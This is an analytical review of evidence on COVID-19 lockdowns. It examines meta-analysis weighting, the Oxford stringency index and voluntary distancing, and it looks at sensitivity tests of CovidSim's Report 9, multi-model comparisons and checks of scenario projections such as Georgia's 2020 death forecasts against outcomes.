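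The meta-analysis weights each study by 1 divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2022), in *Comments on the "John Hopkins" Meta Study*, pointed out that one study had about 90% of the weight in the first version. That study compared each day's rules with deaths on the same day. Since people die weeks after infection, a day's rules cannot affect that day's deaths, so the study had measured how governments respond to deaths.

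The critics, Chernozhukov and colleagues, reanalysed similar data using the rules in force 21 days earlier and found that stricter rules were associated with slower growth in deaths. The regression explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. The critics were not neutral, since the meta-analysis also included one of their studies.

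In the 2024 version, the disputed study still shows lockdowns raising deaths by 11.7%, but it makes up only about 9% of the weighted average. Removing it raises the average reduction in deaths from 3.2% to 4.8%, so the objection to it no longer affects the conclusion much.

The weighting lowers the average. Herby and colleagues converted each result to a percentage and scaled its standard error in proportion, so small effects usually have small standard errors and large weights. One study found a 35.3% reduction with a standard error of 9.1, and another found 2.4% with a standard error of 0.55. Both estimates are about four times their standard errors, but the second has 16 times the weight. The unweighted average of the eight studies is 8.9%, or 11.8% without the disputed study.

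Governments often tighten rules because an outbreak is getting worse, and this reverse causation makes strict places look deadlier. Herby and colleagues think this bias is small, partly because governments copied their neighbours. They add that no European country with more than 100,000 people had more than one recorded COVID-19 death per million when its rules first became strict.

A low death count offers little reassurance because deaths lag infections. At a fatality rate of 1%, one death per million implies about 100 infections per million about three weeks earlier. If infections doubled every 4.3 days, as in the worked example, they would reach about 3,000 per million by the day of the lockdown. Governments could see part of that growth in case numbers and hospital admissions.

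Bias can also make lockdowns look more effective than they were. In a separate study of Sweden, Herby found that the absence of a lockdown had no significant effect on COVID-19 deaths in the short or long run. Earlier studies that compared Sweden with other countries had found an effect. Herby suggests that they partly picked up differences in how far the virus had already spread, and uses the dates of winter holidays as a proxy for that spread because holidaymakers brought the virus home from the Alps. But Sweden is a single country, and finding no significant effect there doesn't rule out a moderate one.

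### The stringency index

The eight studies behind the 3.2% all use the stringency index from the University of Oxford's COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which scores each country's rules from 0 to 100. The index weights nine components equally, so each can add at most about 11 points. One component is public information campaigns, so a full campaign adds as many points as closing every school. However, Brauner and colleagues estimated that the strongest measures in the first wave had about three times the effect of a stay-at-home order.

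Two countries can therefore have the same score with very different rules. The index also gives points for recommendations, so a country that only gives advice can score 44. The average score in spring 2020 was 76 in Europe and 74 in the United States. The index does not measure whether people obeyed the rules or had changed their behaviour before the rules began.

To convert the score into deaths, Herby and colleagues used one study in the meta-analysis, which found that each extra point went with about 0.2 fewer deaths per million people. They multiplied that by the 32 points between 44 and 76 and by Europe's 748 million people, which gives about 4,800 deaths prevented, or 2.8% of the recorded toll. This calculation also assumes that every point is equally effective, whether a country moves from 45 to 50 or from 85 to 90, and whether it has a large outbreak or almost no infections.

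Herby and colleagues defend the index as objective and useful for comparing many countries, but do not rule out that its limits explain why they found so little effect. Jan K, whose project dropped its own database of measures when the Oxford one appeared, advises readers to start by assuming "garbage in, garbage out" when a study correlates the index with deaths.

Studies that use the index don't always find small effects. Fajgenblat, Molenberghs and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*, found a strong link between higher scores and fewer infections across 38 European countries, though the strength of the link varied greatly by country.

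### What the orders cost

To study the economic effect of closure orders, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location records in 2020 to count visits to about 2.25 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting area but on different sides of a state or county border, where customers had the same fears but only one government had ordered closures.

Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and lockdown orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to drop before the orders, fell further in counties that reported more deaths, and shifted towards smaller and quieter shops. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly. Treasury officials in London later drew on these findings.

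Adam Sheridan, Asger Lau Andersen and two co-authors found a similar result in Scandinavia using transaction data from a large bank. Denmark closed much of its economy in March 2020, while Sweden, whose epidemic was similar at first, left most of its economy open. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and about 25% in Sweden, so the Danish restrictions accounted for about 4 of the 29 points. The restrictions reduced spending most among people at little risk from the virus. They made the fall smaller among people at high risk, probably because they felt safer with less virus around.

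These two results agree closely, and they are a serious problem for tools such as DAEDALUS that count the whole fall in output as a cost of lockdown. If restaurants resembled the average American business in the border study, most of the loss that DAEDALUS attributes to closing them would have happened without the order.

However, both studies measure only consumer behavior, over a few months of 2020. They don't capture the output lost when a government closes building sites or factories, or the future earnings that pupils lose when it closes schools.

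An order in one place may also make people elsewhere more careful. Herby and colleagues cite a British survey that was under way when Boris Johnson announced the national lockdown. People who answered just after the announcement were more likely to fear for their future and to have stopped going out than people who answered just before it. If news of orders elsewhere similarly frightened shoppers in places without one, comparing places across a border would understate the economic cost of lockdowns by treating those shoppers' caution as voluntary.

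### Caution on both sides of the comparison

Voluntary distancing affects deaths as well as output. *The relative power of individual distancing efforts and public policies* (Aubert and Augeraud-Véron, 2021) estimated its effect in France with an epidemic model in which each person weighs the chance of infection, judged from daily hospital admissions, against the money and pleasure lost by staying at home. The paper fitted the model to French data and then simulated spring 2020 without a lockdown.

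A model with unchanged behaviour projected about ten times as many deaths as one in which people protected themselves. The same study also concluded that the lockdown saved nearly twice as many lives as individual efforts alone. Since caution already removes nine-tenths of the projected deaths, this most plausibly means that almost twice as many people would have died without the lockdown. Out of every 100 deaths projected with unchanged behaviour, about 10 would remain with caution alone and about 5 with the lockdown as well. A tool that leaves out voluntary distancing would therefore estimate that the lockdown prevented 95 deaths, when it prevented about 5.

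These figures depend on how strongly people in the model react to hospital admissions, which can't be tested against French data from the height of the first wave because France was under lockdown throughout it. In the American model by Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, people's caution lowers deaths by only 11%.

The worked example shows the effect of correcting only one side of the comparison between costs and deaths. The stricter regime costs $15 billion and saves 20,400 lives. If voluntary caution would have produced 87% of both the extra fall in output and the extra cut in contacts, with the order producing the other 13%, as in the spending studies, the looser regime's cut in contacts rises from 50% to 58.7% and its deaths fall from 37,600 to about 20,700.

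| Where the tool includes voluntary distancing | Cost of the stricter regime | Lives it saves | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $15 billion | 20,400 | $735,000 |
| In the cost only | $1.95 billion | 20,400 | $96,000 |
| In the deaths only | $15 billion | 3,400 | $4.4 million |
| In both | $1.95 billion | 3,400 | $570,000 |

In this example, correcting only the economic cost for voluntary distancing makes the lockdown look about six times as cost-effective as it is. Correcting only the deaths, as the experimental setting in the DAEDALUS software does, makes it look a little over one-eighth as cost-effective as it is. A tool that leaves out voluntary distancing comes much closer to the right answer than either partial correction.

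That is partly luck, because it holds only if caution accounts for a similar share of both effects. A lockdown would prevent more deaths relative to its economic cost than the last row suggests if orders mainly stop gatherings, which spread the virus but involve little spending. The spending studies give fairly similar shares for the economic effect, but estimates for infections vary much more. An earlier review by Herby attributed about 9% of the effect of behaviour on the epidemic to orders, while the French model implies that deaths would have nearly doubled without them.

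### Deaths and lost output across countries

Kochańczyk and Lipniacki (2021), in *Pareto-based evaluation of national responses to COVID-19 pandemic*, argued that there is no trade-off between lives and the economy, at least for countries that try to suppress the virus. They compared 25 highly developed countries and ten American states up to 1 November 2020. They measured lockdown by the total drop in visits to workplaces, shops and places of recreation, using Google's phone data.

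Places with more deaths also tended to have more lockdown, with a correlation of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Lost GDP in the first half of 2020 had a correlation of 0.81 with the drop in visits and 0.55 with deaths. Taiwan did best on both deaths and lockdown, followed by South Korea and Japan. New York State, Spain and the United Kingdom were among the worst.

They explain the pattern with two identical countries in which daily cases double each week. Both impose the same lockdown, which cuts cases by a factor of 1.4 each week, but the second country does so a week later. Its cases peak at twice the level and take about two weeks to fall to the first country's peak, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2. The second country therefore has more than twice the deaths and a longer lockdown. The arithmetic is sound and is a good argument for acting early if a country is going to lock down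 anyway.

The correlation itself doesn't show that a stricter policy is free. Google's data count people who stay at home out of fear along with people who obey an order, so a severe outbreak produces both many deaths and a large "lockdown" even if the government does nothing. Countries also differed in how much virus arrived before anyone noticed. Take two invented countries:

| | Mild policy | Strict policy |
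|---|---|---|
| Small outbreak | 100 deaths per million, 2% of GDP lost | 50 deaths per million, 4% of GDP lost |
| Large outbreak | 1,000 deaths per million, 8% of GDP lost | 500 deaths per million, 11% of GDP lost |

In both countries, the strict policy saves lives but reduces output. If the first country chooses the mild policy and the second the strict one, the first has 100 deaths and a 2% loss of output, and the second has 500 deaths and an 11% loss. The country with the stricter lockdown then has both more deaths and a larger loss of output, even though each government faced a trade-off between saving lives and preserving output.

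Herby and colleagues cite a study by Andersson and Jonung of 25 European countries, in which the countries with the strictest rules had the sharpest falls in economic growth and no lower excess mortality (deaths above the normal number). This suggests that strict lockdowns hurt the economy without reducing deaths, whereas Kochańczyk and Lipniacki used a similar comparison to argue for locking down sooner. Neither correlation shows what would have happened to deaths or output in any of these countries under a different policy.

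## How far the answers move when the assumptions change

A sensitivity test reruns a model with one or more inputs changed and the rest kept the same, to measure how much the results change. Much of this testing has been done on CovidSim, the program that Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London used in March 2020 to compare restrictions for Great Britain and the United States.

### Report 9

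CovidSim simulates individual people of different ages, who can infect others at home, at school or work, and in the wider community. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) assumed an R0 of 2.4 and an infection fatality rate of 0.9%. They projected that if governments did nothing and nobody became more careful, 81% of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They called this case unlikely but used it as a baseline for measuring each policy's effect.

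The model's detail has little effect on those totals. The final-size equation gives 88% infected for the same R0, and *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) reports that a much simpler model later produced almost identical results for the UK.

Report 9 compares two kinds of policy. Mitigation slows the epidemic for three months without bringing R below 1. The best version isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept over-70s away from others. It roughly halved deaths, but intensive-care demand still peaked at eight times the available surge capacity. Suppression brings R below 1 and holds cases down until a vaccine arrives. In the version Ferguson and colleagues modelled, social distancing for everyone and school closures start when weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold, stop when they fall to a quarter of it, and restart when they pass it again.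 Isolation and household quarantine continue throughout.

With all four measures, the model projected these deaths in Great Britain over two years:

| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on | R0 of 2.0 | R0 of 2.4 | R0 of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,600 | 8,700 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 400 | 26,000 | 39,000 | 48,000 |
| No measures at all | 410,000 | 510,000 | 550,000 |

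Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by about a third without measures and roughly doubles them under suppression. Deaths are more sensitive to the trigger, the weekly number of intensive-care cases at which suppression starts. Raising it from 60 to 400 multiplies deaths by four or more, although early in the epidemic intensive-care cases would take only 10 to 14 days to grow that much. Part of the increase in deaths comes from later waves, because the same trigger applies to each of them.

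Waiting longer to start social distancing also does little to reduce the time spent under it. At an R0 of 2.4, distancing is in force 78% of the time with a threshold of 60 and 71% with a threshold of 400. The higher threshold saves roughly seven weeks of distancing over two years but leads to about 30,000 more deaths. Ferguson and colleagues did not estimate the economic value of those weeks.

The ranking of policies varied much less than the projected numbers. Three suppression packages ranked in the same order at all 20 combinations of four R0 values and five thresholds. The full set of four measures had the fewest deaths, the package without household quarantine came next, and the one without school closures had the most.

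### Britain's deaths and the matching scenario

Britain's death toll can't test the 510,000 projection, because that figure assumed no response. The suppression scenarios are a closer match, but Britain's epidemic fell outside their range. Ferguson reports that intensive-care cases had passed the highest threshold, 400 a week, by 22 March, the day before the lockdown announcement. He later put R0 at 2.8 to 3, above the highest value in the table. In a further statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023), he estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, at the fast end of what his group had tested.

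The scenarios therefore projected too few deaths in the first wave. About 15,600 people had already died by 9 April, according to the starting point that University of Edinburgh researchers later used to rerun the model. At an R0 of 2.4, the scenario with a threshold of 60 projected only 8,700 deaths in two years. The scenarios also differ from events in the other direction, because the lockdown of 23 March was stricter than any package in Report 9.

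The same scenarios overestimated the peak number of intensive-care patients. Ferguson explains that about 3% of infected people went to hospital, not 4.4%, and that intensive-care stays were shorter than ten days. Many people also died at home or in care homes, while the model assumed that every severe case went to hospital. The model would have looked too pessimistic to a user who checked only hospital occupancy and too optimistic to one who checked only deaths.

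Critics have mostly disputed the fatality rate. Halving it halves projected deaths. Adam Biggs and Lanny Littlejohn, whose 2021 article Marks reposted in *COVID-19 Milestone Series*, recalculated deaths in the scenario without measures, using later estimates of the fatality rate at each age. Their version of the original calculation gave 580,624 deaths in the UK, while the later rates gave 385,351 or 346,637, depending on the source. On those figures, Report 9 overstated deaths by 51% to 68%. Ferguson disagrees, citing later studies that put the rate in Britain's first wave at about 1%.

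The dispute over the fatality rate affects a cost comparison more than it affects Report 9's main conclusion. If hospital demand fell in proportion to the fatality rate, the best mitigation policy would still need almost three times the available intensive-care beds at a rate of 0.3%. But in the earlier example of a country with ten million people, halving the fatality rate would double the break-even cost per death prevented from $735,000 to $1.47 million.

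### Nineteen inputs out of 940

Report 9 varied R0 and the thresholds, but CovidSim has 940 inputs. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested how much the others matter. With advice from the Imperial team, they excluded inputs irrelevant to COVID-19, such as vaccination settings, and varied 60 of the rest in exploratory runs. They then varied the 19 most influential inputs within plausible ranges, running the program 3,000 times per scenario. Every run used the same four suppression measures.

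Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

- the latent period, which matters most in the first weeks
- the share of community contacts that remain under social distancing
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate

Two of the three describe how people respond to restrictions, so more biological data alone would not have made the projections much more certain.

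The researchers measured the spread of both the inputs and the projected deaths as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The inputs had an average spread of about 20%. Deaths had a spread of 61% in the scenario with an R0 of 2.4 and a threshold of 60, about three times that of the inputs, and 39% in the scenario with an R0 of 2.6 and a threshold of 400, about twice that of the inputs.

Report 9's figure of 8,700 deaths was near the bottom of the resulting range. The average was almost twice as high, and a few runs produced five or six times as many deaths. In the other scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with some plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

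Even these wider ranges missed Britain's actual death curve, because the simulated epidemics started too late. The ranges were also partly guesswork. For example, the researchers let the rate of household contact after closures vary by 20% either way and acknowledged that they could as easily have chosen 15%.

The exercise measured uncertainty about deaths under one package of measures at a time, so it did not show how often the ranking of two packages would change. Comparing policies requires running the same random inputs through both packages and calculating the difference in projected deaths. An error in the latent period, for instance, affects both projections, and some of it may cancel out in the difference.

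### When an extra measure adds deaths

The ranking did change in Report 9's mitigation scenarios, where the measures last three months and then stop. These are the results for Great Britain at an R0 of 2.4, with the lowest threshold for starting:

| Measures | Cut in peak intensive-care demand | Cut in total deaths | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and household quarantine | 53% | 31% | 352,000 |
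| The same, plus social distancing for everyone | 33% | 13% | 444,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | 67% | 49% | 260,000 |
| The same, plus school and university closures | 69% | 29% | 362,000 |

Closing schools and universities adds about 100,000 projected deaths, and asking everyone to keep their distance adds about 90,000. To find out why, Rice, Wynne and colleagues in the Edinburgh group reran the scenarios with the public version of CovidSim (*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, 2020).

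Without school closures, the simulated epidemic has a single wave. Most people infected are young, and their immunity helps end the wave while the over-70s are still keeping their distance. With school closures, the first wave is much smaller. When schools reopen, a second wave spreads among younger people, and when the over-70s stop distancing, a third, deadlier wave reaches them.

Projected deaths depend more on who catches the virus than on how many people do. Report 9 assumed a fatality rate of 0.03% for people in their twenties and 9.3% for people over 80, so one infection in the older group is as deadly as 310 in the younger one. Suppose a hypothetical town has 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 are old, with a fatality rate of 5% for the old and 0.1% for everyone else. If 60,000 people catch the virus and the old are infected in proportion to their numbers, 648 people die. If only 4,000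 of the 60,000 are old, 256 die.

The result holds only if the measures end after about three months, no government brings them back, no vaccine arrives, and the epidemic continues until enough people are immune. A retired GP made this point in a reader's letter to The BMJ, *The study conclusions may be misleading*. Report 9 itself projects about 444,000 deaths if isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone run for three months and stop, but 87,000 over two years if distancing can return whenever intensive-care cases rise.

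The conditions did not hold in Britain. England went into lockdown again in November 2020 and January 2021, and vaccination began in December 2020. Ferguson adds that the model treated children as no less susceptible than adults, which overstated the effect of closing schools on the first wave. If closures suppress the first wave less, fewer people are left to be infected in the next wave.

Rice and colleagues reran old scenarios and were not giving advice for the autumn of 2020. But their paper appeared that October, as cases were rising, and one scientist told the Science Media Centre that people might apply its finding about university closures to the wave then under way. Anyone using a scenario tool can make the same mistake by setting an end date for restrictions and reading the death toll without checking what policy the model assumes after that date.

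The replication also found that CovidSim could reproduce Britain's first-wave deaths with an R0 of 3.0 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* said the replication confirmed that the modelling was "robust, reproducible and sound". There is good evidence that the modelling is reproducible. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, released the files for regenerating the tables, which have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which outsiders rerun published code.

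The evidence for "sound" is weaker. Choosing an R0 that fits known deaths is much easier than projecting deaths in advance, and Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changing other inputs might also have made the model fit the data.

### Seventeen models of one county

Projections from independent teams can differ more than any one team's sensitivity test suggests. *Coordinated Strategy for a Model-Based Decision Support Tool for Coronavirus Disease* (Meredith, Grantz and colleagues, 2021) describes groups that modelled the same epidemic in Utah in spring 2020. The University of Utah assumed that 10% of infected people went to hospital, for 11.5 days on average. Intermountain Healthcare, the state's largest hospital system, assumed 2.5% and 7 days. These assumptions imply 1,150 bed-days per 1,000 infections in the university's model and 175 in Intermountain's. The groups' results often differed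 so much that officials were unsure which policies looked better, so the groups began meeting weekly to compare assumptions.

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, turned such a comparison into an experiment. In mid-2020, 16 teams with 17 models projected the same six months, from 15 May to 15 November, in an invented US county of 100,000 people. The county had recorded 180 cases and six deaths. Schools stayed closed throughout, and the teams compared four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces. Averaging the models' probability distributions gave these medians:

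| Rule for non-essential workplaces | Days closed | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 0 | 48,100 |
| Open two weeks after cases peak | 96 | about 26,000 |
| Open when cases fall to 5% of the peak | 129 | about 16,400 |
| Stay closed | 184 | 8,527 |

The models' estimates of infections under immediate reopening varied widely, but all of the models ranked it worst. Rankings were also generally consistent for deaths and peak hospital demand, which surprised Shea and colleagues because so little was known about how well closures worked.

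The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each rule in the table keeps workplaces closed for longer than the one above it, and almost any model in which workplaces spread the virus will put them in the same order. The exercise also stopped after six months, so it leaves out much of what happens after the measures end. Rice and colleagues found that these later effects could cause stricter measures to add deaths.

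The models' agreement on the health ranking also doesn't settle the choice, because ranking the policies by days closed reverses the order. Someone weighing infections against closures needs to know how large the differences are. On these medians, the last 55 days of closure prevent about 140 infections a day, compared with about 290 a day for the 33 days before them. A county might reasonably close for 129 days but not 184. Whether it should depends on the sizes of these differences, which the models disagreed about most.

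The design did remove some false disagreement. In the first round, teams disagreed even on how many days a permanently closed county would be closed. Some counted from the start of the projection (184 days), and others from the stay-at-home order (228) or the state of emergency (244). After a discussion in which nobody knew whose results were whose, all the teams submitted new projections, and this difference disappeared.

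Combining the models also showed how overconfident each was, since a typical model's range was less than half as wide as the combined range. The exercise helped lay the groundwork for the US Scenario Modeling Hub.

Shea and colleagues also compared the stay-closed option with 84 real counties of similar size that kept full or partial stay-at-home orders. The counties had a median of 48 deaths, and the models had projected 73. These figures are reasonably close, but the middle half of the projections ran from 12 to 228 deaths, so many other outcomes would also have fit. The comparison also does not test the models' projections of the deaths that reopening would have caused.

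### How often modellers run such tests

Most published models went through much less testing. Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Prospective COVID-19 Modeling in the US*, reviewed 136 papers from March 2020 to August 2021 that made projections for the United States. Half gave no numerical uncertainty, 36% did not list limitations where readers could easily find them, and only 13% included a sensitivity analysis. The review covered 119 articles from highly ranked journals and 17 preprints, mostly from teams that were sending forecasts to a national project, so modelling work in general may have been worse.

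Nixon and colleagues also report that 47 of about 63 papers that forecast up to four weeks ahead checked their forecasts against later data, while the remaining quarter did not. More than half of these short-term papers showed forecasts from only a single date. The reviewers did not grade the 82 papers with longer projections, because the conditions those papers assumed rarely came true. Lockdown scenarios belong to this group, so a sensitivity analysis is often the only test of them that a reader can hope to find.

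### Assumptions that stay fixed

A sensitivity test shows how stable an answer is within the range the modeller chose. Report 9's projections for suppression missed Britain's first wave partly because the true R0 and starting point both lay outside the range it tested. A wider range would have fixed this, but it can't correct an assumption that is built into the model with no input to vary.

Voluntary distancing is the clearest example, since Report 9 left it out. Ferguson says nobody had a validated model of it. His Imperial colleague Steven Riley included it in a March 2020 paper for government advisers. Riley argued that frightened people would cut their contacts once hospitals were overwhelmed, and that the epidemic would then last up to 18 months and still kill between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. He concluded that mitigation would fail and that the government should choose suppression.

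Ferguson thought such a long epidemic had no precedent, and cited Bulgaria as evidence. After Bulgaria lifted most of its restrictions, a wave in November and December 2020 killed 0.25% of its population, a larger share than Britain lost in two years. People's caution did not spread those deaths over a year or more.

Bulgaria's figures also suggest that models should include people's caution. At a fatality rate of 1%, the death of 0.25% of the population implies that about 25% had been infected. With an R0 of 2.8, immunity alone would not stop an epidemic from growing until about 64% had been infected. Fear, the remaining restrictions or both must therefore have cut contacts before the wave ended. Varying CovidSim's 940 inputs could not show how much of that reduction was due to fear, because none of the scenarios let people react to the deaths around them.

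## Projections checked against what happened

Checking a projection's accuracy means comparing it with the epidemic that followed, which is harder for a scenario projection than for a forecast. A sensitivity test can't measure accuracy because it only compares a model's results with one another.

Comparing a scenario projection with what happened is a fair test of the model only if the projection's stated conditions held, and usually at least one did not. When a condition fails, a good model's projection can be far off, and a poor model can look accurate because its errors happen to cancel.

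A projection can also prevent the outcome it describes. Suppose modellers warn that reopening in June would fill the hospitals, the government waits until July, and the hospitals cope. The warning may then look mistaken even though nobody saw what a June reopening would have done. People who hear the warning and stay at home can have the same effect. John Drake, a modeller quoted in the University of Georgia's *Study projects 1,500 additional deaths in Georgia following relaxation in social distancing*, said that "epidemics are not like hurricanes" because they respond to what people do.

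### Scoring the closest scenario

The most careful attempt to deal with this comes from the US Scenario Modeling Hub. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, ask separately how close any scenario came to events and how well the models did under the scenario that came closest. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the assumptions with later data. The scenarios usually set a low and a high value for an uncertain factor, such as vaccine coverage of 70% or 80%. If the real value fell between them, the scenarios "bracketed" it.
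2. Discard all the weeks after a variant that the scenarios left out became dominant nationally.
3. For the remaining weeks, keep the scenario whose assumptions were nearest to the real values, or two scenarios if the data cannot separate them.
4. Score the projections for those weeks against recorded cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

One score is coverage. If a model gives a 95% range for each week's deaths, the recorded number should fall inside the range 95% of the time. Coverage alone rewards vagueness, since a range from zero to the whole population is never wrong. The second score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For a 95% range it is:

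score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

The score for a 95% range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. Suppose one model projects 200 to 600 deaths and another projects 100 to 900. If 500 people die, the models score 400 and 800. If 700 people die, the first model scores 400 + 40 × 100, or 4,400, while the second still scores 800. The weighted interval score combines the scores for eleven ranges of different widths with the error of the middle estimate.

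Choosing the scenario afterwards gives these modellers an advantage over forecasters, who had to commit to one prediction. The method also tests only the projection for the chosen scenario, while a user deciding between two policies relies on the difference between two projections. Howerton and colleagues did not try to score that difference. They suggest that rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred might better test the models themselves.

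### Georgia in 2020

The COVID-19 Simulator's projections for Georgia can be checked because they are for a specific date. Star-Telegram's *When should your state reopen?* gives projected totals for 30 August 2020 of 1,940 deaths if Georgia kept its restrictions for 12 more weeks, until July, and 23,400 if it removed all of them after four. The press release, Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020), instead describes the deadlier scenario as lifting restrictions gradually over the next month, which sounds much closer to what Georgia was doing.

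Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, let some businesses reopen on 24 April, ended the shelter-in-place order on 30 April and relaxed more rules on 1 June, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Transmission in Georgia, USA* (Wang, Siesel and colleagues, 2021). He renewed the remaining rules around the start of August. The state had recorded 5,632 deaths by 31 August, according to the Georgia Emergency Management Agency's *Situation Report #165* (2020). Georgia ended its order about four weeks sooner than the deadlier scenario assumed, but had less than a quarter of the projected deaths.

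Turgay Ayer, one of the tool's developers, explained in WSB-TV's *New research model predicts second COVID-19 wave in Georgia* that the figures assumed people would behave as they had before the pandemic, with close gatherings and close contact. People did not, and this was the main condition that failed. Wang and colleagues estimate that R reached about 3.5 in Georgia's first wave but about 1.7 in its second. After three rounds of infection, 1,000 infections become about 42,900 at an R of 3.5 and about 4,900 at an R of 1.7.

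Ayer did not expect the scenario's conditions to last either. He said in 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia* that there was a good chance a second wave would bring the restrictions back. Reaching 23,400 deaths would have required the state and its residents to keep going as normal while the death toll rose to about twenty times its late-April level.

The lower projection failed for a different reason. The model underestimated deaths from infections that had already happened, so a change in conditions does not explain the error. Wang and colleagues' case records include 2,127 deaths among people whose cases dated from February to April, and nearly all of them must have caught the virus before the state began to reopen. More than 1,940 people would therefore have died even if Georgia had kept every restriction until July.

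The same records give an upper limit on the deaths the reopening could have caused. Subtracting 2,127 from 5,632 leaves about 3,500 deaths among people who fell ill after April, the most that keeping the order could have prevented by the end of August. The simulator projected that waiting would save about 21,500 lives, about six times the limit for the reopening that Georgia had. Official counts miss some COVID-19 deaths, and some people infected in late August died later, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but still far below 21,500.

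The simulator did better on timing. Ayer expected a surge two to three months after the restrictions ended. Georgia's hospitals had 1,500 COVID-19 patients on 1 May, according to 11Alive's *Coronavirus in Georgia*, and 3,095 on 1 August, according to the agency's *Situation Report #135* (2020).

Two other projections for the state are available for comparison. The Albany Herald's *Georgia Tech model predicts jump in COVID cases, deaths in state* reports a range from another Georgia Tech model, depending on how closely people followed distancing advice. The Washington Times (2020) reports a projection by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre whose forecasts the White House used. The mid-August count comes from the emergency agency's *Situation Report #151* (2020).

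| Projection | Condition | Projected deaths | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Simulator, Georgia | Restrictions stay for 12 weeks | 1,940 by 30 August | 5,632 on 31 August |
| COVID-19 Simulator, Georgia | All restrictions end after 4 weeks | 23,400 by 30 August | 5,632 on 31 August |
| Other Georgia Tech model | Strong to weak distancing | 6,100 to 17,900 by mid-August | 4,727 on 17 August |
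| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | None stated | Almost 5,000 by August | 3,825 on 1 August |
| COVID-19 Simulator, United States | Current orders stay | 86,000 by the end of August | 183,312 on 31 August |
| COVID-19 Simulator, United States | Minimal restrictions | 2.2 million by the end of August | 183,312 on 31 August |

The institute's projection came closest, about 30% too high, but a single number gave the governor no comparison between policies.

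The recorded national death toll, like Georgia's, fell between the simulator's scenarios. The national projection for keeping orders in place was also suspiciously low, since about 60,000 Americans had already died when the newspaper reported it. Most states later relaxed their rules, so the recorded toll is not a fair test of that scenario. In Georgia, the evidence does separate the two kinds of error. The strict scenario projected too few deaths, and the loose one assumed a return to earlier behaviour that never happened. Both errors exaggerate the projected difference in deaths between the policies, which is the number a user needs.

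The University of Georgia group avoided part of this problem by basing its scenarios on how much people moved around instead of which rules were in force. Movement in the state had fallen to 57% of its normal level on 11 April and had recovered to about 74% by the time of the study. The group projected more than 20,000 additional deaths if movement rose to 80%. Phone data record movement, so anyone can check which scenario came closest to what happened. But a governor can't set movement directly, and still needs an estimate of how rules affect it.

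Kemp dismissed the COVID-19 Simulator and said he did not know where its data came from, so its warning probably had little effect on state policy. The warning may have made some residents more careful, but no one can tell from the death count how many.

### The Scenario Modeling Hub

The Hub tried to reduce the errors of single models by having several teams project the same scenarios. According to *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023), coordinators, modellers and health officials (mostly from the CDC) spent one to three weeks agreeing on four scenarios for each round in weekly calls. Two rounds in 2022, for example, combined high or low booster uptake with the presence or absence of a variant that evades immunity.

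Each team then ran its own model. The teams met to compare results and clear up differences in how they had read the scenarios, and they could revise their work. Any team that followed the format could take part, and four to nine did in each round the Hub later scored. On average, the teams published their results five weeks after settling the scenarios.

The Hub's main method for combining projections, the linear opinion pool, averages the models' probabilities, which preserves the disagreement between them. Suppose one model gives a 95% range of 100 to 200 deaths a week and another gives 800 to 1,000. The combined range runs from just over 100 to just under 1,000, which shows the user that at least one model is probably badly wrong. Averaging the ends of the two ranges would instead give 450 to 600, a range that is very unlikely under either model. From the fourth round, the Hub used a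 version that drops the most extreme probabilities before averaging.

Howerton and colleagues scored 14 of the 16 rounds that the Hub ran between February 2021 and November 2022. The other two were a practice round and the one that Omicron made obsolete. These are the results for the weeks when a scenario was close to events:

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the pooled 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
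| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Pooled error score, as a multiple of the score for assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Pooled error score, as a multiple of the score for four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

A 95% range should miss one outcome in 20. The pooled ranges missed about one in five, and a typical single model's ranges missed more than half, which suggests that a single range on a dashboard was much too narrow. These results are stronger evidence against relying on one model than the sensitivity tests, because they compare the models' stated uncertainty with real outcomes.

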